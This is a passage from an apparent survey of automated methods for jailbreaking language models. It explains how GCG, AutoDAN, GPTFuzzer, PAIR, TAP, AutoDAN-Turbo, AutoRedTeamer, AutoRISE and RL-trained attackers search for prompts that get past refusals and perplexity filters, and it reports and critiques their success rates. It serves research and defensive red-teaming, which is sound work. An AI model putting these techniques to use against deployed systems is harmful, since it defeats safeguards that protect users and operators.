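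The most serious gap in the table is variety. Every goal in it applies to one candidate at a time, like the judge in the basic loop. The closest to an exception is EEE, by Casper and colleagues, which adds a penalty for prompts that resemble one another to the goal of getting a harmful reply, but the table doesn't show this penalty. The omission reflects the methods as much as the survey. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most earlier prompt-injection attackers optimise success and the number of queries, and leave diversity implicit.

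### Widening the state

If the state is a set of prompts, the goal can include variety across the whole set. One such set is an archive, which stores the best prompt found for each combination of features. None of the 20 methods in the table keeps an archive, though several keep a library of templates. The newest of these methods date from 2024, and researchers have since used many other things as the state.

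| What the state is | What one step changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A suffix | One token | GCG |
| A prompt | Its wording | PAIR |
| A conversation | The next message, or a return to an earlier point | Petri |
| An archive of prompts | One entry | Rainbow Teaming |
| The attacker's weights | Many numbers, each by a little | GPT-Red |
| A library of written strategies | One description | AutoDAN-Turbo |
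| A program that writes attacks | Some of its code | AUTORISE |

The label "continuous" makes sense for reinforcement learning if the attacker's weights play this role, because training gradually shifts the probability distribution over prompts. A written strategy is different again because it describes a trick that a language model can turn into many prompts.

The most recent work searches over programs. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents rewrite the code of token-swapping algorithms such as GCG. The agents' best attacks on one safety model succeeded on up to 80 per cent of test requests, compared with at most 50 per cent for existing algorithms, but *Claudini* reports that genuinely new ideas were rare. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) keeps an archive of entire red-teaming systems. A language model writes several new systems in each generation, and the one with the highest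 success rate joins the archive. An optional setting favours systems whose attacks differ from earlier successes. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) changes how the testing system is organised while that system is working on a case.

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, sort methods by search space alone, into four levels: tokens, prompts, descriptions of strategies, and programs. This covers recent work better than a choice between prompts and suffixes, but it leaves out the goal and the operation, and it has no level for attackers whose weights change. *AUTORISE* and *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) both class Rainbow Teaming as a prompt method. That correctly describes what the target receives, but it leaves out the archive, which determines whether a new prompt is worth keeping. Even a method's state space can be hard to identify. Gautam and colleagues put the genetic version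 of AutoDAN at the token level, whereas Lin and colleagues list it as a prompt searcher that uses templates.

Gautam and colleagues also tested how much a wider search space helps. A coding agent had 30 rounds to improve an attack program against GPT-4.1, always starting from the same nine techniques. In one version, it could change only numerical settings, such as how often to use each technique. In another, it could also add new techniques as written templates, and in the last, it could rewrite any of the code.

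| What the agent could change | Mean success rate, last 13 rounds | Best single round |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Settings and written techniques | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Any of the code | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The wider space did better on average, but the best rounds of the last two versions were almost equal. Much of the benefit of rewriting code therefore seems to have come from sustaining a high rate. When the agent could only add templates, each new one restored novelty for a round or two before the prompts became repetitive again. Novelty affected the score, which gave 60 per cent of its weight to success and 10 per cent each to differences among the prompts, novelty relative to recent rounds, the range of harms and the range of targets. The experiment used a single target model, so the gaps may differ in size for other models.

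A wider state is also slower to evaluate. Each round of this experiment ran a whole program for five minutes, so each version visited about 30 states, compared with the 256,000 suffixes in one run of GCG. With so few tries, the search relies on the agent to propose sensible changes, so the agent gets detailed reports on each round.

The agent didn't always need to add new techniques. In a longer run against four moderately well-defended models, 90 per cent of its successful prompts came from three of the techniques it had started with. But against two better-defended models, the original techniques stalled at a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent, and two techniques that the agent added later produced 97 per cent of the successes.

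## How do searches that edit tokens or recombine templates work?

Before coding agents searched over whole attack programs, search methods edited the attack text itself. Some swap single tokens in a suffix. Others merge, reword or cut up jailbreaks that people have written. Most of these methods date from 2023, and newer methods still reuse parts of them.

### Ranking token swaps with gradients

GCG looks for the suffix that makes a chosen opening phrase most probable. A model writes its reply one token at a time, so the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If x is the whole input, including the suffix, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the tokens of a three-token phrase, the loss is

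L(x) = −log [ p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × p(r₃ | x, r₁, r₂) ]

If the tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.0045 and the loss is 5.4. The first token contributes 4.6 of this because the model would normally start to refuse there.

Lowering the loss is difficult because text has no true gradient. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a number, such as the brightness of a pixel, but a token can't be changed by a tiny amount. Zou and colleagues work around this by writing each token as a list with one entry for every item in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The model's arithmetic would also work with fractions in the list, so the program can calculate the rate at which the loss changes with each entry. If that rate is g_a for the current token and g_b for a replacement, the swap should change the loss by about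 g_b − g_a. The program can therefore rank the replacements at each position by g_b alone, lowest first.

One gradient calculation estimates the effect of every possible swap on the loss. The estimates are rough because they treat the loss as changing in a straight line, while a real swap jumps all the way from one token to another. GCG therefore uses them only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlisted swaps to find the actual losses. Suppose the current loss is 6.9, and the estimated changes for three swaps are −2.0, −1.5 and −0.4. Running the model gives actual changes of +0.3, −0.7 and −0.1. GCG makes the second swap, which lowers the loss to 6.2, and calculates new gradients.

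An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way, but it chose one position in advance and compared replacements only there, whereas GCG compares swaps across the whole suffix. With the same number of model runs per step, GCG got Llama 2 to produce an exact harmful string in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for AutoPrompt. The gap was much smaller when the model only had to comply with a request in its own words, with GCG succeeding in 56 per cent of cases and AutoPrompt in 45 per cent.

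GCG can also find one suffix for many requests. It sums their losses and adds another request only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. A suffix that Zou and colleagues trained on 25 requests worked on 84 of 100 new requests to Llama 2.

The search needs white-box access and a great many model runs, but no queries to a closed target until the suffix is ready. In 2023, a suffix trained on four open models worked on 47 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, 29 per cent to GPT-4 and 2 per cent to Claude 2. Success on closed models rose during the first half of the run and then started to fall, with no such reversal in the loss on the open models. The suffix was probably overfitting to the open models.

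### Adding readability to the goal

GCG's loss measures only how likely the model is to start its reply with the target phrase, so nothing steers the search away from gibberish suffixes, which are easy to filter out. A filter can calculate a prompt's perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability, and reject any prompt above a threshold.

Two methods, both confusingly named AutoDAN, appeared in October 2023 with the aim of getting past such filters. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, kept the gradients but changed the goal. Their program scores each candidate token t as

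w × log p(opening phrase | text so far, t) + log p(t | text so far)

The first term is GCG's goal, multiplied by a weight w, and the second rewards tokens that continue the text naturally. Their relative influence changes automatically with how predictable the next token is. Many tokens are about equally likely after "the roses will flower in", so the first term mostly determines the choice. The second term has much more influence after "Great Brit", where almost all the probability is on "ain".

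They also changed the search so that the program writes the suffix from left to right, choosing each token before starting the next. They trained suffixes on 25 requests against the Vicuna model and tested them on 25 new requests. They set the filter's threshold to flag 10 per cent of ordinary user prompts.

| Method | Perplexity of the suffix | Success without a filter (%) | Success with a filter (%) |
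|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96 | 0 |
| GCG with a readability penalty | 1,143 | 87 | 21 |
| Gradient-based AutoDAN | 12 | 88 | 88 |

An attack counts as successful here if the reply doesn't open with a known refusal phrase. When Zhu and colleagues checked replies by hand, they found that this test overstated the success rate on Vicuna by about 10 per cent. The differences in success rate are far larger than that, and they suggest that a readability term helps but that the order in which tokens are written matters too. GCG has to change tokens in the middle of a finished string, where a new word can make everything after it incoherent.

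Some of AutoDAN's suffixes used tricks that people use in jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting or a foreign language, though the search had no examples to copy. The suffixes were readable but much more predictable than ordinary user prompts, which had a median perplexity of 126. AutoDAN needs the same access as GCG and a similar amount of computation. It typically reached its best success rate after about 200 steps, with 512 candidates per step, or roughly 100,000 model runs.

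### Breeding prompts

The other *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of prompts and replaces most of it in each generation. GPT-4 creates the first population by rewriting a well-known jailbreak that a person wrote. Each generation then goes through four steps.

1. The program gives every prompt a fitness score, which is GCG's loss with the sign reversed.
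2. The best 10 per cent pass to the next generation unchanged. The program draws parents for the remaining places at random, favouring fitter prompts. A prompt whose loss is lower by 1 is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent.
3. In crossover, which happens half the time, two parents exchange sentences at several breakpoints.
4. In mutation, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening to each new prompt, GPT-4 rewrites the text.

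The search stops when the target's reply contains no refusal phrase, or after 100 generations.

Here is a crossover between two harmless templates, where the request is to tell the reader that they have won a car:

- **Parent A:** "You are writing a quiz for a garden club. Make every question cheerful. Question one is: [request]."
- **Parent B:** "Please translate a notice into French. Keep it under fifty words. The notice reads: [request]."

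If the parents exchange everything after the first sentence, one child is "You are writing a quiz for a garden club. Keep it under fifty words. The notice reads: [request]." Every sentence is grammatical, but "the notice" refers to nothing earlier in the template. A mutation might then turn this into "Write a notice of under fifty words for a garden club's quiz night. Include this item: [request]." The result is a coherent template that neither parent contained.

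Liu and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributed. The algorithm succeeded on 28 per cent of requests to Llama 2 when it started from a plain instruction and varied it with simple synonym swaps. Starting from the human jailbreak raised this to 42 per cent, and using GPT-4 for the rewriting raised it to 58. Adding a search over individual words brought it to 66 per cent, compared with 43 for GCG. Most of the gain therefore came from the human jailbreak and GPT-4's rewriting. The word search scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, and replaces near-synonyms elsewhere with high-scoring words. It also kept the loss falling after the simpler version had levelled off.

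This method needs the probabilities that the target assigns to its tokens but not its gradients, so it requires less access than GCG but more than many products allow. A search took about 12 minutes per request on one graphics processor, compared with 15 for GCG. The method's prompts vary little because they all derive from a single jailbreak, and selection keeps favouring the variants that already do well. Prompts that Liu and colleagues developed against Llama 2 avoided a refusal on 66 per cent of requests to an early version of GPT-3.5, but on less than 1 per cent of requests to GPT-4.

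### Fuzzing with a growing library

Software testers have used fuzzing since 1990 to find crashes by feeding a program large numbers of random or altered inputs. Many fuzzers keep any input that causes new behaviour and use it to produce more inputs. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to jailbreak templates, starting from a library of 77 that people had written. In each round, it picks a template and has ChatGPT make a new one in one of five ways: writing another in a similar style, merging it with a second template, adding text at the start, shortening it or rephrasing it. GPTFUZZER then inserts a request into the new template, sends the result to the target model and has a trained classifier judge the reply. It adds the new templates that succeed to the library and discards the others.

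Choosing which template to alter is a problem in itself, because a program that always picks the most successful one will soon produce only its descendants. A standard solution scores each template as

average reward + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where N is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the program has picked this template, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 0.3 and 100 rounds have passed. A template that has averaged 0.4 over 19 picks scores 0.60, while one that earned 0.1 on its only pick scores 0.74 and goes next. GPTFuzzer uses a version of this rule on a family tree of templates, and reduces the reward for long lines of descent.

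In the main test on Llama 2, the program tried each new template on 100 requests, so its limit of 50,000 queries allowed only 500 templates. The best human template worked on 20 per cent of the requests, and the best new one on 60 per cent. The five best human templates together covered 47 per cent, and the five best new ones covered 87 per cent. When the program picked templates at random, its best template worked on 37 per cent and its best five covered 55 per cent. Among versions limited to one kind of alteration, the one that merged templates did best, at 47 and 72 per cent.

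Fuzzing needs only the target's replies, and the number of queries depends heavily on the starting library. Yu and colleagues attacked 46 requests on which every human template had failed. Starting with the five best human templates, GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46 after an average of 22 queries each. Starting with only templates that had never worked on Llama 2, it succeeded on 21, within a limit of 500 queries per request. Failed templates can therefore still lead to successful ones. However, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the new templates often share the same expressions or structures, and that finding a truly new kind of attack is hard. GPTFuzzer also leaves the wording of the request unchanged, so a simple keyword filter might catch it.

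### Joining templates and rearranging grammar

Template composition is simpler than crossover because it joins or nests whole templates. A program could put the garden-club quiz inside the translation task and ask for the finished quiz in French. The 77 templates in GPTFuzzer's starting library would give 77 × 76, or 5,852, ordered pairs. Building the pairs requires no access to the target, and testing each pair on a single request takes one query. FuzzLLM, one of the methods Lin and colleagues list, works this way. The prompts get longer and more contrived with each added layer, and the method only combines tricks that are already known.

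JADE changes the grammar of the request instead. A parser turns a sentence into a tree by dividing it into a subject and a predicate, the predicate into a verb and an object, and so on down to single words. A program can extend, replace or move a branch and still have a grammatical sentence. For example, it could extend the object in "The assistant announces a prize" to "a prize that the garden club donated", then move that branch to the front to get "It is a prize that the garden club donated that the assistant announces."

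Grammar mutation rearranges a prompt's syntax tree, producing sentences with many nested clauses. The meaning hardly changes, but safety training may not have covered the new wording. The method needs only the target's replies, and it uses one query to test each variant and none to produce it. Its drawbacks are that people rarely write sentences with so many nested clauses, and that changing the syntax doesn't create a new pretext such as role play.

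Lin and colleagues suggest that human strategies and automated searches could make up for each other's weaknesses. Strategies can direct a search to promising areas, and people can extract new strategies from the prompts it finds.

### REPRO

The most recent of these methods, *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), automates much of that exchange. It combines a genetic algorithm with a library of 58 written strategies, 21 of which a language model added during earlier runs. A small open model, running on one consumer graphics card, starts with 24 prompts. It mutates the better ones, merges two or three at a time, and drops weak candidates before querying the target. It also gets a classification of the target's last refusal to guide its rewriting, a kind of feedback that other methods rely on entirely.

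REPRO learns which strategies to use. It weights each strategy by its past success, its relevance to the latest failure and how little it has been tried, then chooses at random, favouring higher weights. GPTFuzzer chose between templates in a similar way. Choosing between strategies should carry over to new requests better than choosing between templates, since a strategy doesn't depend on particular wording.

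Alotaibi and Ahmed report a 100 per cent success rate on 50 requests for each of 36 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and Grok 4.1. They got the same result on a set of 100 requests with four targets and a set of 200 with eleven. No target is newer than 2025. The search could continue until the judge accepted a reply, so these figures don't measure how often it would succeed with a fixed number of queries. Across the 211 searches with query logs, the median was 24 queries and the maximum was 5,589.

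The median of 24 equals the size of the starting population, so more than half of these searches succeeded before any crossover or learned choice could help. In most runs, up to eight of the starting prompts also came from attacks that had worked on earlier requests. The headline result is therefore little evidence of how much crossover and learned choice contribute.

The judge is a more serious problem, because the same model, Qwen3-8B, both guided the search and counted the successes. Alotaibi and Ahmed had two other models re-judge 365 replies from five of the targets. They concluded that Qwen3-8B was the strictest of the three, but their table of counts shows the opposite. GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 replies that Qwen3-8B had accepted as successful attacks, and accepted only 6 that Qwen3-8B had rejected. The sample doesn't represent all 36 targets, so it can't give a corrected success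 rate, but the true rate is probably below 100 per cent.

A smaller experiment is better evidence about the design. It removed one component at a time, used no attacks from earlier runs, and limited each of 50 requests to 100 rounds.

| Version | Success on GPT-4o-mini (%) | Success on Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full REPRO | 100 | 98 |
| Without classifying refusals | 100 | 94 |
| Without crossover | 90 | 90 |
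| With strategies chosen at random | 88 | 90 |
| Without carrying over the best prompts | 90 | 94 |

Crossover and the learned choice of strategies each seem to help with about four to six of the 50 requests, but each version was run only once, and no individual comparison was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. GPTFuzzer already uses a language model to combine attack prompts, although Alotaibi and Ahmed describe their crossover as the first to do so. AutoDAN also uses crossover, but their comparison table lists both methods as lacking it. REPRO adds an instruction to work out why each parent prompt succeeds before combining them.

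REPRO can also search for a single prompt that works on a whole set of requests. For a set of 50, it found one after 26 rounds on Qwen3-8B, 89 on GPT-4o-mini and 193 on Llama 3.1 8B. Alotaibi and Ahmed call this coverage, but they are measuring the number of requests a prompt works on rather than the variety of attacks, so one trick that works on every request would get the maximum score. They tested each prompt on the same 50 requests used in the search, whereas Zou and colleagues tested GCG's suffixes on new ones.

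The program has other built-in goals, including shorter prompts, fewer suspicious words and success under different developer instructions. It can keep prompts that do well on different goals but, unlike an archive, it doesn't keep one for each combination of features. The experiments tested only the success rate, so they don't show whether these extra goals lead to more varied attacks.

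## How do language models revise prompts from feedback?

The score in a genetic algorithm shows only that one prompt did better than another. The target's reply contains more information, such as whether the target refused, misunderstood or gave half an answer. An attacker language model can read the reply and rewrite the prompt to fix whatever seems to have gone wrong. This needs only black-box access and usually far fewer queries than swapping tokens.

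### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model revises its prompt after each failure. The program adds the failed prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score to the attacker's conversation. The attacker then writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, without the history that the attacker can read.

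PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel, with at most three prompts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries. Chao and colleagues preferred many short conversations to a few long ones because success was most likely on the first or second prompt. Much of PAIR's success therefore seems to come from starting afresh many times rather than from repeated revision.

PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 harmful requests against the open model Vicuna, 73 against Gemini Pro, 51 against GPT-3.5 and 48 against GPT-4. Successful searches took between 10 and 33 queries on average. PAIR did badly against Llama 2 (4 successes) and two early Claude models (3 and none).

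PAIR varies its attack prompts through random sampling and by using three versions of the attacker's instructions, one recommending role play, one logical argument and one appeals to authority. Against Vicuna, the role-play version produced 82 of the 88 successes.

### TAP

In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) found that many of PAIR's opening prompts used nearly identical strategies and that most of its prompts had drifted from the original request. Their method, TAP, turns PAIR's single line of revision into a tree, with four steps in each round.

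1. The attacker writes four revisions of every surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model removes revisions that no longer ask for the same thing, before they reach the target.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. The program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

With at most ten rounds, the limit is 10 × 4 × 10, or 400 queries. Here is a smaller tree for the web page about roses, with two revisions per prompt and two survivors per round. (The scores are invented, and the drawing leaves out the other revisions in the last round.)

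```
Goal: the summary tells the user they have won a car
├── A. Notice of a competition (4)
│   ├── A1. Notice with a closing date (5)
│   └── A2. Review of a new car: off topic, never sent
└── B. Letter from a reader (3)
    ├── B1. Letter thanking the garden club (7)
    │   └── Letter with an editor's introduction (10): success
    └── B2. Letter in verse (2): dropped
```

B scored lower than A in the first round but led to the successful attack, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring prompt would have missed it. Branching produces variety partly because B1 and A1 have different conversation histories, which give the attacker different material to work from when it revises them.

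Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 requests.

| Target | PAIR success (%) | PAIR mean queries | TAP success (%) | TAP mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 | 39.6 | 90 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44 | 47.1 | 84 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 40.3 | 94 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24 | 55.0 | 60 | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 60.0 | 4 | 66.4 |

Removing branching reduced success on GPT-4 Turbo the most, from 84 to 48 per cent, even though the researchers gave this version 40 separate attempts at each request to make up for its narrower search. Removing the check for off-topic prompts reduced success to 72 per cent and raised the average number of queries to 55.4.

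The rates in the table are based on GPT-4's labels, and GPT-4 also guided the search. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the replies by hand, TAP's lead over PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 40 percentage points to 18.

### Feeding old prompts back in

PAIR and TAP start afresh with every request. A simple way to reuse earlier prompts is to keep them in a pool and show the attacker a few as examples. Language models can learn a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

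*Be a Multitude to Itself* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a pool in a two-stage "prompt evolution" framework. The breadth stage starts with 12 prompts. In each step, the program gives the attacker a topic, one high-scoring example, one low-scoring example and a poem, and asks for a new prompt. The poem is meant to suggest metaphors and other indirect phrasing. An evaluator scores the target's reply, and the new prompt joins the pool with its score.

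The depth stage then varies these prompts by narrowing the topic, reordering the words, shortening the request or spreading it over an imaginary dialogue. For the prize announcement, the breadth stage might produce a new story about a garden club, and the depth stage might turn that story into a conversation between two members. The two stages together produced 4,800 prompts for eight target models.

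The breadth stage succeeded 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47 per cent for the best earlier method tested. The four depth variants averaged between 56 and 64 per cent, and most produced prompts that were more varied in wording, meaning or both. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the prompts share, so a lower score means more varied wording. On the score for meaning, higher means more varied. An experiment with GPT-3.5 as the target tested what the attacker needs to be shown.

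| What the attacker was shown | Success (%) | Self-BLEU | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong example, weak example, poem | 80 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Strong example, poem | 63 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Two strong examples, poem | 68 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Strong example, weak example | 73 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Li and colleagues included the weak example to promote diversity, but removing it made the prompts more varied and less successful. Replacing it with a second strong example made them less varied. This may be because every example gives the attacker something to imitate, and two strong examples tend to resemble each other. The poem helped on all three measures, perhaps because it brought in material from outside the pool.

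### Libraries of written strategies

AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to store the useful trick from an old prompt without the incidental wording. It defines a strategy as whatever change in a prompt raised the judge's score. The program compares two attempts, and if the second scored higher, another language model describes the difference and names it.

Suppose the bare instruction about the car scored 1 and produced a plain summary of the rose page, while a competition notice scored 4. The stored strategy might be "present the message as the page's own news". The program files it under the plain summary, the reply that came before the improvement. If a page about tomatoes later produces a plain summary too, the program looks up strategies filed under similar replies and picks those that raised the score most.

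The attacker's next instructions depend on how much the strategies in the library raised the score in the past. If the best strategy gained more than 5 points, the attacker uses it. If the gains were between 2 and 5, it may combine several. If none gained 2 points, its instructions are to avoid those strategies and find another. The library therefore adds variety by both supplying ideas and ruling out weak ones.

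Liu and colleagues built the library with 50 practice requests and then five passes through HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, the finished library had 56 strategies. The method succeeded on an average of 57.7 per cent of requests across eight target models, compared with 26.0 for TAP and 22.8 for PAIR. The test reused the 400 HarmBench requests, which would normally be a serious problem, but success dropped by less than 4 per cent on requests from other datasets.

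The library in *AutoDAN-Turbo* lacked some useful strategies, since adding seven from published papers raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 88.5 to 93.4 per cent. The paper also reports a success rate of only 3.0 per cent on Claude 2, so a large library doesn't guarantee success against every target.

A later system, *DARWIN* (2026), screens its pool of 200 strategies more strictly. It filters out redundant ones and tests each candidate on a separate model before admitting it.

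Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on newer targets in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, using 100 requests and only 10 queries for each. Their own method, JSB, runs six conversations with different starting strategies. Its judge separately estimates whether a reply engages with the request and how specific it is, then multiplies the two. A reply with 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for specificity scores 0.18. If a reply's score beats the conversation's previous best, the attacker keeps its approach and tries to improve either specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. Otherwise, it switches strategy.

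| Target | PAIR (%) | TAP (%) | AutoDAN-Turbo (%) | JSB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 67 | 44 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 62 | 22 | 66 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 15 | 4 | 19 |

A judge that played no part in the searches counted the successes. TAP's tree search still performs well. JSB leads it by only four requests on each of the last two targets, which could easily be chance. The small budget may be unfair to AutoDAN-Turbo, whose first attempt at each request uses no strategy because there is no reply yet to look one up with.

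### Adding attacks from research papers

AutoDAN-Turbo learns mainly from its own attempts, while AutoRedTeamer (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also learns from other people's research. One agent searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaks and scores them for novelty and reported results. It then proposes attacks based on the promising papers, either taking an attack directly from one paper or combining ideas from several. A coding model turns each proposal into a short program, tests it on part of HarmBench and revises it if the attack succeeds less than 30 per cent of the time.

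A second agent carries out the attacks, choosing from this toolbox based on a record of which attacks and combinations have worked on similar requests. Variety therefore comes mainly from new papers, and combining attacks adds more.

The toolbox in *AutoRedTeamer* started with four attacks that the researchers supplied, including PAIR, and the agent added eight. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers' attacks succeeded on 75 per cent of requests, the agent's on 78 per cent, and the full toolbox on 82 per cent. The paper's text gives 86 per cent for the full toolbox, but the table for this comparison and the main results table both give 82, which is probably correct.

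If each version faced the same 240 requests as in the main test, the full toolbox succeeded on about 10 more requests than the machine-proposed attacks alone and about 17 more than the human-proposed ones. These gains are modest, and the full toolbox had eight attacks while each subset had four. Several of the "machine-proposed" attacks also came from papers that people wrote. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that an agent can use published attacks, but weak evidence that it can invent better ones.

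The toolbox helped more against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 28 per cent of requests. The best single human-written prompt succeeded on 14 per cent, and PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo each succeeded on 5 per cent or less. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo did better than AutoRedTeamer, with success rates of 76 and 69 per cent respectively.

Mehrotra and colleagues counted only queries to the target, and TAP usually needed fewer than 30. Zhou and colleagues counted every call to a language model. By that count, TAP used between 632 and 762 calls per request, compared with about 26 for PAIR. AutoDAN-Turbo needed only 8 calls per request against Llama 3.1, but it first used 60,000 to build its library. *ECHO* (2026) also notes that these methods spend compute on the attacker model at every revision.

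### Editing the attack program

A strategy library is a list of descriptions, and fixed code controls how they are used. AutoRISE, from Gautam and colleagues, searches over programs, so its agent can change that code as well. A library might contain the entry "put the announcement in a quiz". A program could also send quizzes only to the models they have worked on before, rewrite each quiz a second time, or generate a new cipher for every prompt.

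At the start of each round, the coding agent receives a report on the previous one, with the success rate of each technique on each target, sample replies and the judges' reasons. The agent writes down a hypothesis about what helped or hurt, edits the program to test it, and runs the new version. It keeps the edit if the overall score rises and otherwise restores the previous version. It also keeps its notes in a file, so it can use what it learned from failed edits in later ones.

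In the experiment that compared three levels of freedom, the agent with full access to the code changed the program's structure. It wrote eight functions that merge existing techniques, made the choice of technique depend on the type of harm, and added 42 institutional settings, such as official inquiries, for the program to use.

Gautam and colleagues then took 200 successful prompts from each of two longer runs. The first run targeted four moderately well-defended models, and the second targeted GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. They tested both sets of prompts, along with eight existing collections, on five models that neither run had used. The table includes JBDistill-Bench, the existing collection with the highest average.

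| New target | JBDistill-Bench (%) | First AutoRISE set (%) | Second AutoRISE set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.0 | 88.0 | 43.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6 | 65.0 | 41.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 40.5 |
| Grok 4 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Average | 23.0 | 40.0 | 35.7 |

The headline improvement of 17 points is the difference between the first two averages. Much of it comes from GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller relative of a model that the first run had attacked. Without GPT-4.1 mini, the averages are 19.5, 28.0 and 33.8, and the second set looks best. Gautam and colleagues suggest that attacking well-defended models forced the agent to find more general weaknesses. That explanation fits the results for Kimi and Grok much better than those for GPT-5.2.

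They also report gains of up to 16 points on well-defended models. The largest gain was on o4-mini, which the second run had attacked directly. On GPT-5.2, the gain over the best existing collection was about 7 points.

Nearly all of the second run's successes came from two techniques: a random letter cipher, which the prompt teaches through examples, and a long series of harmless questions and answers before the real request. Both were new to the program, but the literature that Liu and colleagues reviewed in 2024 already included attacks using very long inputs. The agent's instructions also listed techniques and gave some hints for attacking the strongest models. As with AutoRedTeamer, it is hard to tell how much the agent invented and how much it recognised as useful.

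The two runs cost $116 in total. The first found 579 successful prompts at about 7 cents each, and the second found 258 at about 29 cents each. Prompts that had worked on GPT-5.4 worked again only about 29 per cent of the time.

### Why attackers still repeat themselves

A language model draws each prompt from a probability distribution that depends on its input, so with the same input it keeps producing the most likely ideas. Suppose an attacker model has a 2 per cent chance of trying a cipher each time it is given the same instructions. The chance that it never tries one in 30 independent attempts is 0.98^30, or about 55 per cent. More samples make a cipher more likely to appear, but most of them will be variations on the idea the model produces most often.

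Feedback changes the attacker model's input, but it can also make repetition worse. As the conversation grows, the attacker's own attempts take up more of it, and language models tend to continue patterns in their input. Chao and colleagues found that PAIR's success fell in conversations of more than 50 steps because the attacker got stuck in a loop. Mehrotra and colleagues found that an attacker was more likely to go off topic again when its earlier off-topic prompts were included in its input.

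With example pools, this problem persists from one request to the next. Li and colleagues tested two earlier pools that made room for new prompts by dropping either the oldest or the newest example. The resulting prompts were close to copies of one another, with Self-BLEU scores of 0.91 and 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

Written strategies avoid copying the exact wording, but the attacker still has to think of them and turn them into prompts. Liu and colleagues started with a library of 21 strategies and let Llama 2 7B, as the attacker, continue learning against seven targets, but it added no new strategies. Stronger attackers added up to 14. In AutoRISE, the agent that could only add templates wrote seven new ones, but the average difference in meaning between prompts levelled off at about 0.40 even as the library grew.

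None of these attackers update their weights, so a new request or a fresh conversation can at least partly reset them. Training an attacker's weights can make a preference last, as *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found when one kind of framing came to dominate an attacker's successes.

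## What happens when a model is trained to write attacks?

Training an attacker's weights can make it far more successful, but also far more repetitive.

### Four ways to generate questions

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to get offensive replies from a chatbot by asking it conversational questions. The chatbot was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Another copy of Gopher wrote the questions, and a smaller classifier judged the replies. The researchers compared four methods for generating questions.

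1. In zero-shot generation, the attacker sees only the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and continues the list. The researchers collected half a million different questions this way.
2. In few-shot generation, the list already contains five of those questions. The program picks them at random but favours questions that drew offensive replies.
3. In supervised learning, the attacker trains on the zero-shot questions that worked. It sees each one only once, which limits how closely it copies them.
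4. In reinforcement learning, the supervised attacker writes new questions and earns a reward that rises with the judge's score. It also pays a penalty for drifting away from the version it started as.

The zero-shot questions drew an offensive reply 3.7 per cent of the time, but that amounted to 18,444 offensive replies without anyone writing an example. The table compares the methods and includes reinforcement learning at three penalty strengths. A higher Self-BLEU means more repetitive wording. The last row covers 2,598 opening questions that crowdworkers wrote for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

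| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 0.42 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 0.44 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7 | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7 | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3 | 0.84 |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7 | 0.49 |

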